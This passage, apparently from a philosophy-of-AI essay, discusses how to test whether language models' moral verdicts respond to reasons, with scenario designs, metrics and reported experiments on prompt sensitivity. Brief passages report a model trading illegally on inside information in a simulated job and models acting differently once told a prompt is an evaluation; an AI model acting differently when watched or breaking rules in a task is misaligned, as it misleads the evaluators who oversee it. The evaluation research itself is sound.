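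Still, her condition is stronger than Fischer and Ravizza's. On her view, a person who recognises many moral reasons but could never have seen what was wrong with a particular act can't be blamed for it. But she holds that someone who does the right thing for the right reason deserves praise even if that person could not have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a fuller set of examples shows that this asymmetry between praise and blame is false.

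Fischer and Ravizza's own position is harder to place. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that their theory tries to stay neutral about the nature of reasons. They replied that one might believe in objective moral reasons and demand responsiveness to them, but that being connected to such reasons is not enough for responsibility, because a manipulator could have created the connection. Their neutrality fits the factual reading best. Some theories hold that all of a person's reasons come from his own goals, and these might imply that Hugo is missing nothing if his goals concern only height. But a clause that lets Hugo pass does very little to exclude bizarre moral outlooks. The sensible compromise for a test is to use the reasons reading with considerations that hardly anyone disputes, such as pain, and to leave out the sisters' disagreement.

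### Whether a model's verdicts are about anything

A language model has not seen Jim or the television on which he might have missed a film. It has only the description in its prompt and what it learned in training, mostly from text that people wrote. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this counts against the model being responsible.

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way a thought is *about* something. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog. The thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about something only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thinker's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's kind derived. The argument is that responsibility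 requires an agent that can commit itself to actions and regard them as its own, that this takes intrinsic intentionality, and that language models have only the derived kind.

Keshet groups language models with the thermometer because their training rewards them for matching statistical regularities in language, whether or not the sentences are true. Keshet also appeals to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. If every symbol gets its meaning only from its relations to other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could mean something in the world. Some models also process images or sound, but Keshet cites studies suggesting that these models rely heavily on text and sometimes describe things that aren't there.

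The thermometer is an awkward example to use against grounding, though, because its output tracks the facts very well even though its intentionality is entirely derived. A model's verdicts could track the facts in the same way, which is all that the factual reading requires. If Keshet is right, the more basic problem is that the model doesn't recognize reasons at all, so the test would measure the grounding of a pattern that only looks like recognition.

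The symbol grounding problem bears more directly on the factual reading, since it concerns what could connect the model to the world at all. The obvious connection is through the people who wrote the text, many of whom were describing a world they could see. A reader who has never been to Peru can learn from a book that Lima is on the coast, and her belief is connected to reality because the writer's was. Keshet could reply that the reader has seen other coasts and the model has not. That is a fair point about what the model understands, but it doesn't show that an indirect connection falls short of *minimal* grounding.

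Keshet's account of training also leaves out the later stage, in which graders rate the model's answers. Some of these ratings depend on the world rather than on text, for example on whether a computer program the model wrote works.

Keshet also argues that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's outputs. On this view, written reasoning makes no difference, because a model that drafts several lines of thought selects among them by likelihood, consistency or an external score rather than by weighing them as reasons. But a process governed by statistical correlations could also be guided by reasons. Electrical and chemical signals govern everything in Matilda's brain, and she still sees her mother's injury as a reason to stop dancing. Whether a mechanism is receptive depends on which reasons it would recognise across different cases, whatever it is made of. We therefore have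 to test whether a model's verdicts follow reasons, since calling its process statistical doesn't settle the question.

Keshet does suggest one sign that language models don't follow reasons. A model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Whether this counts against the model depends on the contexts. If the broken promise was to meet a friend for lunch, and the person who made it is driving an injured stranger to hospital, both answers are right. If the user asked for a speech for a debating contest, the justification isn't a verdict. The example would count against the model if the contexts differed only in the way that Jim's differs from Jill's, but it would then show a defect in the pattern rather than a lack of contact with reality.

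### Whether taking pain as a reason requires feeling it

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks algorithms lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a human being but has no experiences. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. She says a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy groceries is likewise following an instruction, and that the person's strained arms are not a reason *for the robot*, since it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. For an AI that feels nothing, she says, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

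Neither example shows a failure on the factual reading. The zombie knows that the woman's foot hurts, but Véliz doubts that it takes the pain *as* a reason, so her objection belongs to the reasons reading.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reason". For Véliz, a reason is something that matters to the agent, who cares about it because she understands its moral significance. In Fischer and Ravizza's sense, the woman's pain is a reason not to stand on her foot, whether or not the zombie feels anything. Véliz must then show that a being without feelings could not treat the pain as a reason. She argues that feeling works as an "internal moral lab". When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, and this moves us to act differently. She doesn't require us to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a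 woman in labour.

Fischer and Ravizza don't rule out the opposite view. In *Replies*, they consider Alfred Mele's question of whether an isolated community of beings without emotions could be responsible, given that such beings might still want others to do well and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. They say the question exposes a difference between accounts of responsibility. They favour the account on which being responsible means being a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, though they aren't certain it is correct. On another account, it means being a fair target for judgements of right and wrong, a condition these beings seem to meet more easily. Beings without emotions might still have sensations, so this doesn't settle Véliz's question, but it suggests that receptivity as Fischer and Ravizza understand it doesn't obviously require feeling.

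Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. In her example, Aleks can take a short path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short path, and let it change his decision. A person can have one of these capacities and be weak in another. For example, he may know that causing pain is a reason against an act but be bad at noticing pain, perhaps because he finds faces hard to read.

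Semler argues that noticing a reason, taking it as a reason and adjusting a decision to it do not require consciousness. We often notice pain by seeing or feeling something, but we can also learn of it from someone's report, and what matters is having the information. An agent takes the pain as a reason when it counts that information as a reason in evaluating its options. A being without experiences could do this if it believed that helping a stranger was right and wanted to do what was right. Adjusting a decision, which Semler calls "regulative control" (the phrase means something else in Fischer's work), means deciding differently when the reasons differ. Someone dividing money between two people might change the shares after learning what each would spend it on, or that one had stolen from the other. Véliz says that an agent has to *feel* the pull of a reason to adjust a decision in this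 way. Semler answers that people often follow their reasoning without any such feeling, and that if we learned that someone's apparently sensible decisions had never involved one, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring reasons.

The first two capacities roughly correspond to the factual reading and the reasons reading. Changing a decision is mostly a matter of reactivity, although a questionnaire can detect a changed verdict. Semler doesn't support the correctness reading, since she says that moral agents don't need a correct moral theory.

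I find Semler's reply to Véliz convincing about noticing and less so about taking something as a reason. Her nonconscious agent needs beliefs and desires, and her evidence that these need not involve experience comes from people like Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country but feels nothing in particular about it. Kaitlyn's case shows that a belief needn't come with a feeling, but because she is conscious, it leaves open whether a being that had never felt anything could have beliefs. Semler admits a similar gap when she discusses moral understanding, calling her claim to some extent speculative because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She puts the burden of proof on those who think that some minimal experience is necessary. She doesn't claim that existing AI systems have the capacities she describes, and her argument doesn't answer Keshet, because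 unfelt beliefs would still have to be about something.

One of Véliz's worries doesn't depend on sentience. She imagines a programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid making people suffer, so he tells it not to make people cry. This works until a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but the algorithm still relies on a stand-in for what matters, and sooner or later a case will come up that nobody foresaw. Language models don't run on lists of rules, but training could easily teach them a stand-in too. If most stories that condemn an act also mention tears, a model might learn to condemn whatever makes people cry. It might then condemn the vaccination but not the emptying of a sleeping child's savings account.

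### Two ways to check

We can test for stand-ins by changing a fact in a scenario and seeing whether the verdict follows the fact or the wording. Suppose Nadia uses her neighbour's ladder while he is out. The morally important fact is whether he had agreed to it. One version says that she "borrowed" the ladder and another that she "took" it, and each version comes with his permission or against his wishes. If a model's verdicts follow the fact, they will look like this:

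| | "Nadia borrowed the ladder" | "Nadia took the ladder" |
|---|---|---|
| He had told her she could use it | permitted | permitted |
| He had told her not to use it | wrong | wrong |

A model that followed the wording would call both "borrowed" cases permitted and both "took" cases wrong. We need all four versions because, if we compared only "borrowed" with permission and "took" without it, this model would give the same answers as one that followed the permission. Each version also has to state outright whether the neighbour agreed, because "took" on its own hints that he didn't, and a model could reasonably pick up the hint. A model that called all four cases wrong would fail on the reasons reading even if it understood the story well, because it would be ignoring the neighbour's permission.

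This check is limited because Nadia is fictional, so the verdicts only have to track the facts in the story. Warren would do well on it, because if we told him that one neighbour had an aerial and another had none, his verdicts about sawing would track that difference perfectly.

The other check is to supply a false premise and see whether the model corrects it. For example, someone might ask, "Antibiotics cure colds, so is it wrong for a doctor to refuse them to a patient with a cold?" Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the supposed reason against refusing does not exist. A model whose verdicts are grounded in reality should point this out. A model that accepts the premise could still give verdicts as orderly as Warren's. It might rate refusing as worse when the cold is severe, and worse still when the patient is a child, so the order of its verdicts would not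 reveal the problem.

If the question began "Suppose that antibiotics cured colds", the model should go along with it rather than object, so it is worth asking both wordings. We can also vary the kind of premise. "Taller people's interests count for more, so..." tests the reasons reading, and a model that accepted it would be reasoning like Hugo. But if the premise were "Eating meat is wrong, so...", we couldn't call accepting it a failure without deciding which of the two sisters was right.

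When a model does accept the claim about antibiotics, we can't tell why from the verdict alone, so we can ask it separately whether antibiotics cure colds. If it answers no, it had the fact but ignored it in its verdict, perhaps in deference to the person asking. If it answers yes, it has made a factual mistake, and we can show it the evidence and ask about the doctor again. The guest who thought there was lard in the bread would change her mind at this point, while Warren would suspect that someone had paid for the evidence.

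## Building the test from many scenarios

The questions about Nadia's ladder and about antibiotics check whether a model's verdicts are grounded in the facts. Each covers only a handful of cases, so we can learn little from them about whether the verdicts form an understandable pattern. To test that, we need many scenarios and must know in advance which verdicts may differ and which should stay the same.

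Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mostly test whether a model can match human judgements. Agreement with people is the wrong measure of regular receptivity, because a vegetarian disagrees with most of her neighbours about eating bacon, yet her pattern of judgements is easy to understand. So the test has to compare a model's verdicts with each other.

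### Fixing the mechanism

Critics of Fischer and Ravizza object that nobody can say when a person's mechanism has stayed the same. With a model, the tester can at least record what stays fixed: the exact version, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also counts the date on which the company served the model as part of what the experiment measures. The date can matter because companies sometimes change what runs under the same model name.

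Uncontrolled differences in temperature or prompt placement can hide the effect of the reasons. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put seven models in a simulated job where they could trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in about 5% of runs at temperature zero and 53% at temperature 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every temperature. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

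The cautious course is to treat each combination of settings as a separate mechanism and to claim receptivity only for the combination tested. A company that adds its own system prompt would then have to run the test again. We can't split mechanisms much more finely than that, for the same reason we couldn't give Tony a separate mechanism for each person he meets.

### Writing the scenarios

The tester next picks a kind of reason, such as harm to a bystander, and writes a series of scenarios in which that reason gets stronger. Suppose Omar wants to use a loud machine today to finish a shelf. He knows what the noise will do to his neighbour, and he could just as easily wait until Monday, when she will be away. The eight versions of the story differ only in the effect on her, which rises from a faint hum for a minute to complete deafness. For each version, the tester asks the model to classify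 using the machine today as wrong, permitted or required.

The mildest case should be one that almost everyone finds permissible, and the gravest should be one that almost everyone finds wrong. Otherwise a model that condemned all eight might simply be right. There should also be no dispute about which of any two cases is worse. Libert and colleagues ensure this by changing a single quantity. In one of their scenarios, an agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. It also helps to check the order with people. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked 80 participants to rate harms designed to be mild or severe. The participants rated the severe ones about 1.4 points worse on a seven-point scale.

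The tester doesn't need to know where the line between permitted and wrong falls, because two thoughtful people might draw it at different steps of Omar's series and both would have an understandable pattern.

The next changes are irrelevant ones, such as a new name for Omar, a different colour for the machine, or the same facts in other words. It is hard to guarantee that a change is irrelevant, since even moving the story to Sunday morning might matter in a quiet village. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories ahead of moral scenarios to see whether they would sway models. They excluded stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse a person from ordinary duties. They also included emotionally flat stories as a control, to separate the effect of mood from the effect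 of extra text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model edit their Reddit posts, and two reviewers then checked 100 of the results. Both reviewers thought every edit had preserved the conflict, but only 94% passed all the checks. The rest had small faults, such as a shift in tone.

Relevant changes alter a moral reason. The neighbour might have agreed to the noise in return for a free holiday, or the machine might be pumping water out of a cellar where someone is trapped. If no such change ever affected a model's verdicts, that would count against its receptivity to moral reasons, but a single unchanged verdict proves little. Fränken and colleagues generated 50 dilemmas from templates and asked people to judge ten of them. Participants judged an act less permissible when the harm was a means to the good result rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent caused the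 harm or failed to prevent it made no clear difference, although many philosophers think it should.

Finally, the tester repeats the test in other settings and with other kinds of victim. The neighbour might be a child, a surgeon or a man just out of prison, and the noise might come from a hospital or a school. Eight steps, eight kinds of victim, five settings and three wordings make 960 prompts. Sampling each prompt 20 times gives 19,200 answers, each from a fresh conversation so that the model can't see its earlier verdicts. By comparison, Huang collected more than 1.35 million answers.

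### Asking which facts count

Suppose a model permits Omar to go ahead although his neighbour will have a headache all evening. It may not recognise the headache as a reason, or it may recognise it and give the shelf more weight. The verdict is the same either way, so the tester also has to ask, "Which facts in this story, if any, count against using the machine today?" In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide the task further by asking for the morally relevant features of a case, a weight for each (adding up to 100), the reason each matters, an overall judgement, and any further information that would help.

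It is best to ask the question about facts in a separate conversation. If it comes after the verdict, the model may list only the facts that support that verdict. If it comes before, the list may change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 13% to 30% of verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 13% on a plain rerun.

A model that lists the headache and still sides with Omar has given it less weight than we might, but that doesn't show the model is blind to it. If the model never lists the headache, however the tester words the story, that is evidence that it doesn't recognise the headache as a reason. A model might also condemn Omar but list only the town's noise regulations. It would then have reached the expected verdict the way the shoplifter reaches his, without taking the neighbour's suffering into account.

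A model's list of morally relevant features can also mislead. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models only to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short scenarios. They then added irrelevant material to the scenarios and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old. They warn that a model producing generic, template-like lists would score as perfectly stable while having no sensitivity. To catch such a model, the tester also needs to make relevant changes. For example, if the neighbour is away for the weekend, her headache should drop off the list.

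### What to measure

The first thing to measure is how much a model's verdicts vary when nothing changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use normalised entropy, which for a single prompt is

$$NE = \frac{\sum_{v} p_v \log (1/p_v)}{\log K}$$

where the sum runs over the verdicts that occur, $p_v$ is the share of answers giving verdict *v*, and *K* counts all the possible verdicts. It is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers spread evenly over all the verdicts. If a model answers "wrong" 16 times out of 20 and "permitted" 4 times, with "required" available but unused, the result is 0.46.

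Irrelevant changes call for a flip rate, which is the chance that an answer to the edited prompt differs from an answer to the original. Plain resampling also produces flips, so we subtract those. Counting only "wrong" and "not wrong", let *p* be the share of "wrong" for the original prompt and *q* the share for the edited one. Then

$$F = \underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{flips after the edit}} - \underbrace{2p(1-p)}_{\text{flips on resampling}}$$

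In the example of Jim and Jill, both rates were 0.8, so both terms are 0.32 and *F* is zero, as it should be. If the model had condemned the broken promise to Jill only 20% of the time, *F* would be 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

This simple version can go negative. If the edit moves the model from 80% to 100%, its answers become steadier, and *F* is −0.12 even though the edit had an effect. Subtracting the average of the two prompts' own resampling flip rates fixes this and gives $F = (p-q)^2$. Because the difference is squared, a shift of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the flip rate, so it is better to compare *p* and *q* directly as well. That takes more than 20 samples, since with 20, two rates near 0.8 will often differ by more than ten points by chance.

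It matters where in the series the tester makes the irrelevant edit. Huang models a forced answer as

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where θ is the model's underlying leaning on a scale from −1 to 1, *m* is the push that the wording gives in one direction or the other, and *s* measures how gradually the model passes from one answer to the opposite one. Take an invented model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1. On a case where its leaning is 0.9, it gives the same answer more than 99.9% of the time under either wording and looks immune. Where its leaning is 0.05, one wording gets that answer 92% of the time and the other 18%. The push is identical in both cases, so the edits belong near the model's own tipping point.

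Two measures describe the graded series. Order violations, *V*, are the share of all pairs of steps in which the model condemns the milder case more often than the graver one. If $c_i$ is the number of times it answers "wrong" at step *i* of *n*, then

$$V = \frac{\text{number of pairs } i<j \text{ with } c_i > c_j}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The range, *R*, is the condemnation rate at the last step minus the rate at the first. It runs from −1 to 1.

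*V* compares every pair of steps because comparing only neighbours can miss many reversals. *Where Paths Split* (2026), which concerns ways of steering a model's moral preferences, uses a violation rate that counts only drops between adjacent steps. Suppose a model is given eight steps, ordered from the mildest harm to the most serious, and condemns them 14, 15, 16, 17, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times. Only one of the seven adjacent pairs is a drop, but the model condemns each of the four mild harms far more often than any of the four serious ones, and *V* is 16/28.

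The remaining measure is the accuracy of a simple rule. The tester finds the rule that best fits the verdicts on half of the scenarios, such as "wrong from step five on, unless the victim agreed", and counts how many verdicts it predicts correctly in the other half. The idea is that someone who knows part of an understandable pattern can work out much of the rest. Each series should be kept whole within one half, because if step four of a story is in one half and step five is in the other, the rule has hardly anything left to predict.

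### Three invented models

The counts below are invented. Each shows how many times out of 20 a model answers that it is wrong for Omar to use the machine.

| Step | Effect on the neighbour | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hears a faint hum for a minute | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | Has to close a window | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | Has a headache for an hour | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | Has a headache all evening | 4 | 2 | 20 |
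| 5 | Can't sleep that night | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 6 | Has ringing ears for a month | 16 | 6 | 20 |
| 7 | Loses some hearing for good | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 8 | Goes completely deaf | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| | ***V*** | 1/28 | 13/28 | 0 |
| | ***R*** | 0.95 | −0.40 | 0 |

Model A behaves much as we would hope. Its single violation, at steps three and four, is not a concern, because if its true rates there were 20% and 25%, samples of 20 would still come out in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. The rule "wrong from step five on" predicts 84% of its answers. No rule that gives one verdict per step could do better, because the remaining misses all come from the model's answers varying when the same step is resampled.

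Model B gives fairly firm verdicts that have no connection with how badly the neighbour suffers. No rule of the form "wrong from this step on" predicts more than 56% of its answers. Its *V* is 0.46, close to the 0.44 we would expect from tossing a fair coin for every answer, but its counts are too extreme for coin tosses. They are 18 and 19 out of 20 at some steps and 2 and 3 at others, while a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses about once in 5,000 tries.

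The rule "wrong at odd-numbered steps" predicts 81% of B's verdicts. Perhaps the tester, without noticing, called the neighbour by her name in those versions and "the neighbour" in the others. An observer could learn and use that rule, so B's verdicts do have a pattern, but not in how B responds to harm. The tester therefore has to choose the kind of reason before looking at the answers.

Model C has no order violations, and the rule "always wrong" predicts it perfectly. But it condemns Omar even for a faint hum, so it is orderly but unreceptive, and only *R* detects this. Other ways of scoring a series would pass C. Libert and colleagues divide the net change between the two ends of a series by the total movement along the way, after a correction for chance, and they count a flat series as perfect. Their method would also give a perfect score to a model that condemned Omar less and less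 as the damage grew. This suits their dilemmas, where both options are defensible and neither direction is right, but not a series about harm, where the tester can be sure only of the direction.

### A fourth model, and the trouble with averages

Suppose the tester runs Omar's series with eight kinds of neighbour. Model D gives the same answers as Model A for seven of them. When the neighbour is a man just out of prison, Model D never answers "wrong", even if he goes deaf.

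D's mean range is 7 × 0.95 / 8 = 0.83, which most people would call a good score. Its mean *V* is lower than A's, since a series with no condemnations has no violations. The rule "wrong from step five on" still predicts 80% of D's answers, only four percentage points less than for A. D has the same kind of blind spot as Tony, but none of these averages would lead anyone to suspect it.

The fix is to report *R* separately for each kind of victim and look at the lowest value, which is 0.95 for A and 0 for D. With many groups, the lowest value will sometimes be low by chance, so the tester should retest that group with fresh samples before drawing conclusions.

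Averaging can also produce a consistent ranking from inconsistent choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of cruelty and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of examples of differing severity and presented each in two orders, giving twelve sets of choices per model. They tested whether each set of choices fitted some ranking of the wrongs. No ranking fits if, for example, a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than cruelty.

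When Wasson and colleagues averaged over the twelve sets, four of the five models produced a neat ranking, with physical cruelty at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve individual ones. They call this an aggregation artifact, and add that even a genuine ranking would not show that a model weighs moral values, because a process with no moral content could also produce one.

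### Adjusting to new information

Testers have sometimes relied on much less than a pattern. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter 2024), an early attempt to test language models for reasons-responsiveness, defines it as the ability to adjust decisions in response to new information or recognised inconsistencies. Porter set the temperature of four models to zero and told them about a self-driving car that must kill either two pedestrians or its one passenger. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter then told each model that the passenger was its mother, all four sacrificed the pedestrians.

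Porter kept adding pedestrians until each model changed its decision again. GPT-4 switched at 8 pedestrians, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 20, o1-preview at 3 and Claude Opus at 5. When friends pleaded with the models, these thresholds rose to 10, 500, 5 and 30 respectively. Porter concluded that the models were reasons-responsive, and specified that the hypothesis would have failed if their decisions had never changed.

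By that standard Model C fails, but Model B passes easily, since it changes its verdict at every step. The rising number of pedestrians resembles a graded series, but Porter's results give only the number at which each model first switched. We therefore don't know whether a model that would sacrifice its mother for 20 pedestrians would also do so for 21. We would need to know that to judge whether the model is regularly receptive, as with the $5 million and $6 million tickets.

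The standard is also too generous about what counts as a reason. Porter counts a model as responsive when it gives in to its friends' pleading. When the models reviewed their decisions, they recognised that social pressure had unduly influenced them, and Porter counts revising those decisions as responsive too. A test that classifies changes as relevant or irrelevant in advance can't count both giving in to the pressure and correcting for it as successes.

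### Where the test breaks

Models may have seen the scenarios in training. Kilov and colleagues suspected this in their 2025 study because they had taken their first twelve vignettes from published research. On those, every model did at least as well as ordinary people. On twelve new ones, with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. Because these vignettes were also more cluttered, we can't tell how much of the drop came from their being new.

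*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general version of the worry, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Learning from other people's verdicts does not by itself rule out regular receptivity, since children do it too. A model that handled familiar stories well and unfamiliar ones badly would be a problem, because the test would then contain too many familiar ones. It helps to write new scenarios and keep them private, though a new dispute about a noisy neighbour still resembles thousands of old ones.

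The form of the answer is another source of error. A model's yes or no reflects its verdict, but also its preference for one of the words and for whichever option comes first or last on the page. To separate these, Huang asked models whether they approved of an act and whether they opposed it, with the options in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.91 for inconsistency between the two questions, where 1 is the maximum. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and a preference for the last option for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost perfectly consistent on the same questions, but when Huang used neutral labels such as A and B, it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. So a tester who only asks each question both ways could pass a model with this kind of bias.

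Offering only two options distorts the answers as well. When *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-way dilemmas, fifteen models' choices changed substantially. Researchers disagree about the effects of forced choice. According to *GYROval* (2026), some studies find it weakens the preferences that models appear to have, others find that models' cultural leanings grow stronger without it, and one finds the format makes little difference.

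Free-text answers avoid these problems but introduce others. Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had a second model record which side each decision favoured. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results were consistent with the tested models' numerical ratings of the same acts. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, translate free-text answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden so that they can count contradictions, but they tried this on only three fairly small models.

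A model that isn't asked for a verdict may not give one. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and showed models only the Reddit posts, the share of responses that blamed the writer fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Sorting such responses is also subjective, since two human annotators agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. It isn't obvious which way of asking reveals the model's real pattern, so the safest choice is to test the one people will use.

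A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note about a donation biased models' answers, and telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. If this happens with moral scenarios, we would be measuring how a model treats testers, which might differ from how it treats landlords and tenants. Stories that differ only in how deaf a neighbour becomes look a lot like a test, which is another reason to put each in a separate conversation. Searching a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only partly, because some companies release summaries of that reasoning, which may omit the suspicion.

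Nobody has a principled pass mark. Fischer and Ravizza say that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement, and using numbers doesn't change that. Coin-tossing gives a *V* of 0.44, which marks the bottom of the scale, but nothing marks how close to zero is close enough. The choice of threshold can decide the result. Wasson and colleagues found that 36 of their 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking if at least half of the answers on each pair had to follow it, but only 8 did if nine-tenths had to. Combining several measures into one score doesn't provide a pass mark either. Libert and colleagues take a geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the total zero, but they have no figure above which a model counts as coherent.

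Even if all the other difficulties were solved, the tester would have only finitely many prompts, while regular receptivity is a claim about what a mechanism would recognise across all the relevant possible cases. If a model made no mistakes on 960 prompts drawn at random from some larger collection, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on the whole collection was below about 0.3%. But nobody can draw at random from all the situations a model might meet. Blind spots also aren't scattered at random. D's errors all concern one kind of person, so testers find them only if they think to include him. If the tester had used only the other seven kinds of neighbour, D's answers would have been identical to A's, no matter how many samples of those stories the tester took.

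## What experiments find when scenarios are changed

Most experiments make a morally irrelevant change to a scenario and count how often the model's verdict flips. A flip can mean that the model is responding to something that isn't a moral reason, which counts against regular receptivity. It can also be resampling noise, or a sign that the case is close, since a sensible person may waver over whether to report a colleague who takes pens home from work. Fewer experiments make relevant changes, where the worry is that the verdict stays the same.

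### Small edits to a quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest of the experiments with irrelevant changes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 quarrels, posted on the Reddit forum between January and March 2025, in eleven ways each, producing roughly 30,000 altered versions. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the writer, the other person, everybody or nobody was at fault. All four models came out between September 2024 and April 2025.

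Three of the eleven edits were small changes that deleted a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark that the day was unusually warm. Six added a persuasive remark, and two changed the narrator's voice. A verdict on the edited post counts as a flip if it differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original.

| Model | Originals on which three runs disagreed | Flips after small edits | Flips after persuasive remarks | Flips after a change of voice |
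|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |

Small edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts overall. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this as mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the unedited posts. That comparison slightly overstates the noise, since three runs have more chances to disagree than one run has to depart from the usual verdict. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 90% of the time and one other verdict 10% of the time. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the majority of three only about 12% of the time. The flip rate expected from noise alone is therefore between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the first column. For GPT-4.1 that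 is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below its actual 7.3%, so small edits seem to have had a modest real effect on it, as they did on Claude. For DeepSeek the expected rate is 4.5% to 8.9%, and resampling noise could account for all of its flips.

Some of the real effect may even reflect well on the models. In one post about body image, at least three of the four models changed their verdicts after the edit deleted the sentence giving the writer's height and weight, a detail that may have been relevant.

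### Who is telling the story

Changing the narrator's voice had a much larger effect than the small edits. Keeping the first person but dropping the forum's jargon and ending with "Am I at fault?" flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, with the writer called "the main person", flipped 27.3%. In 37.9% of the quarrels, the verdict stayed the same under the small edits but flipped when the voice changed.

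Resampling noise can't explain flips on that scale. They look like a real defect in the pattern, since changing the story from first to third person did not change the events. A judge could have a good reason to treat the two accounts differently, because people describe their own quarrels in a self-serving way, while a third-person account reads like established fact. But a judge who discounts the writer's version for that reason should become kinder to the writer when the story is in the third person, and the models instead moved from blaming one party to blaming both or neither.

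How serious a defect these flips are depends on whether they occur in close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by running 200 of the original posts fifteen times each and measuring how much the verdicts varied. Verdicts that varied more across runs also flipped more often after the post was edited. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Their fitted curves predict a flip 15% to 25% of the time where a model gave its usual verdict about 98% of the time, and 35% to 55% of the time where it split roughly 65 to 35 between two verdicts.

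Wavering on close cases explains part of the instability. The rest is more troubling, because a flip rate of 15% or more is high for posts on which the model almost always gives the same answer when the prompt is rerun. A model can answer one wording consistently and still reverse its answer when the wording changes slightly.

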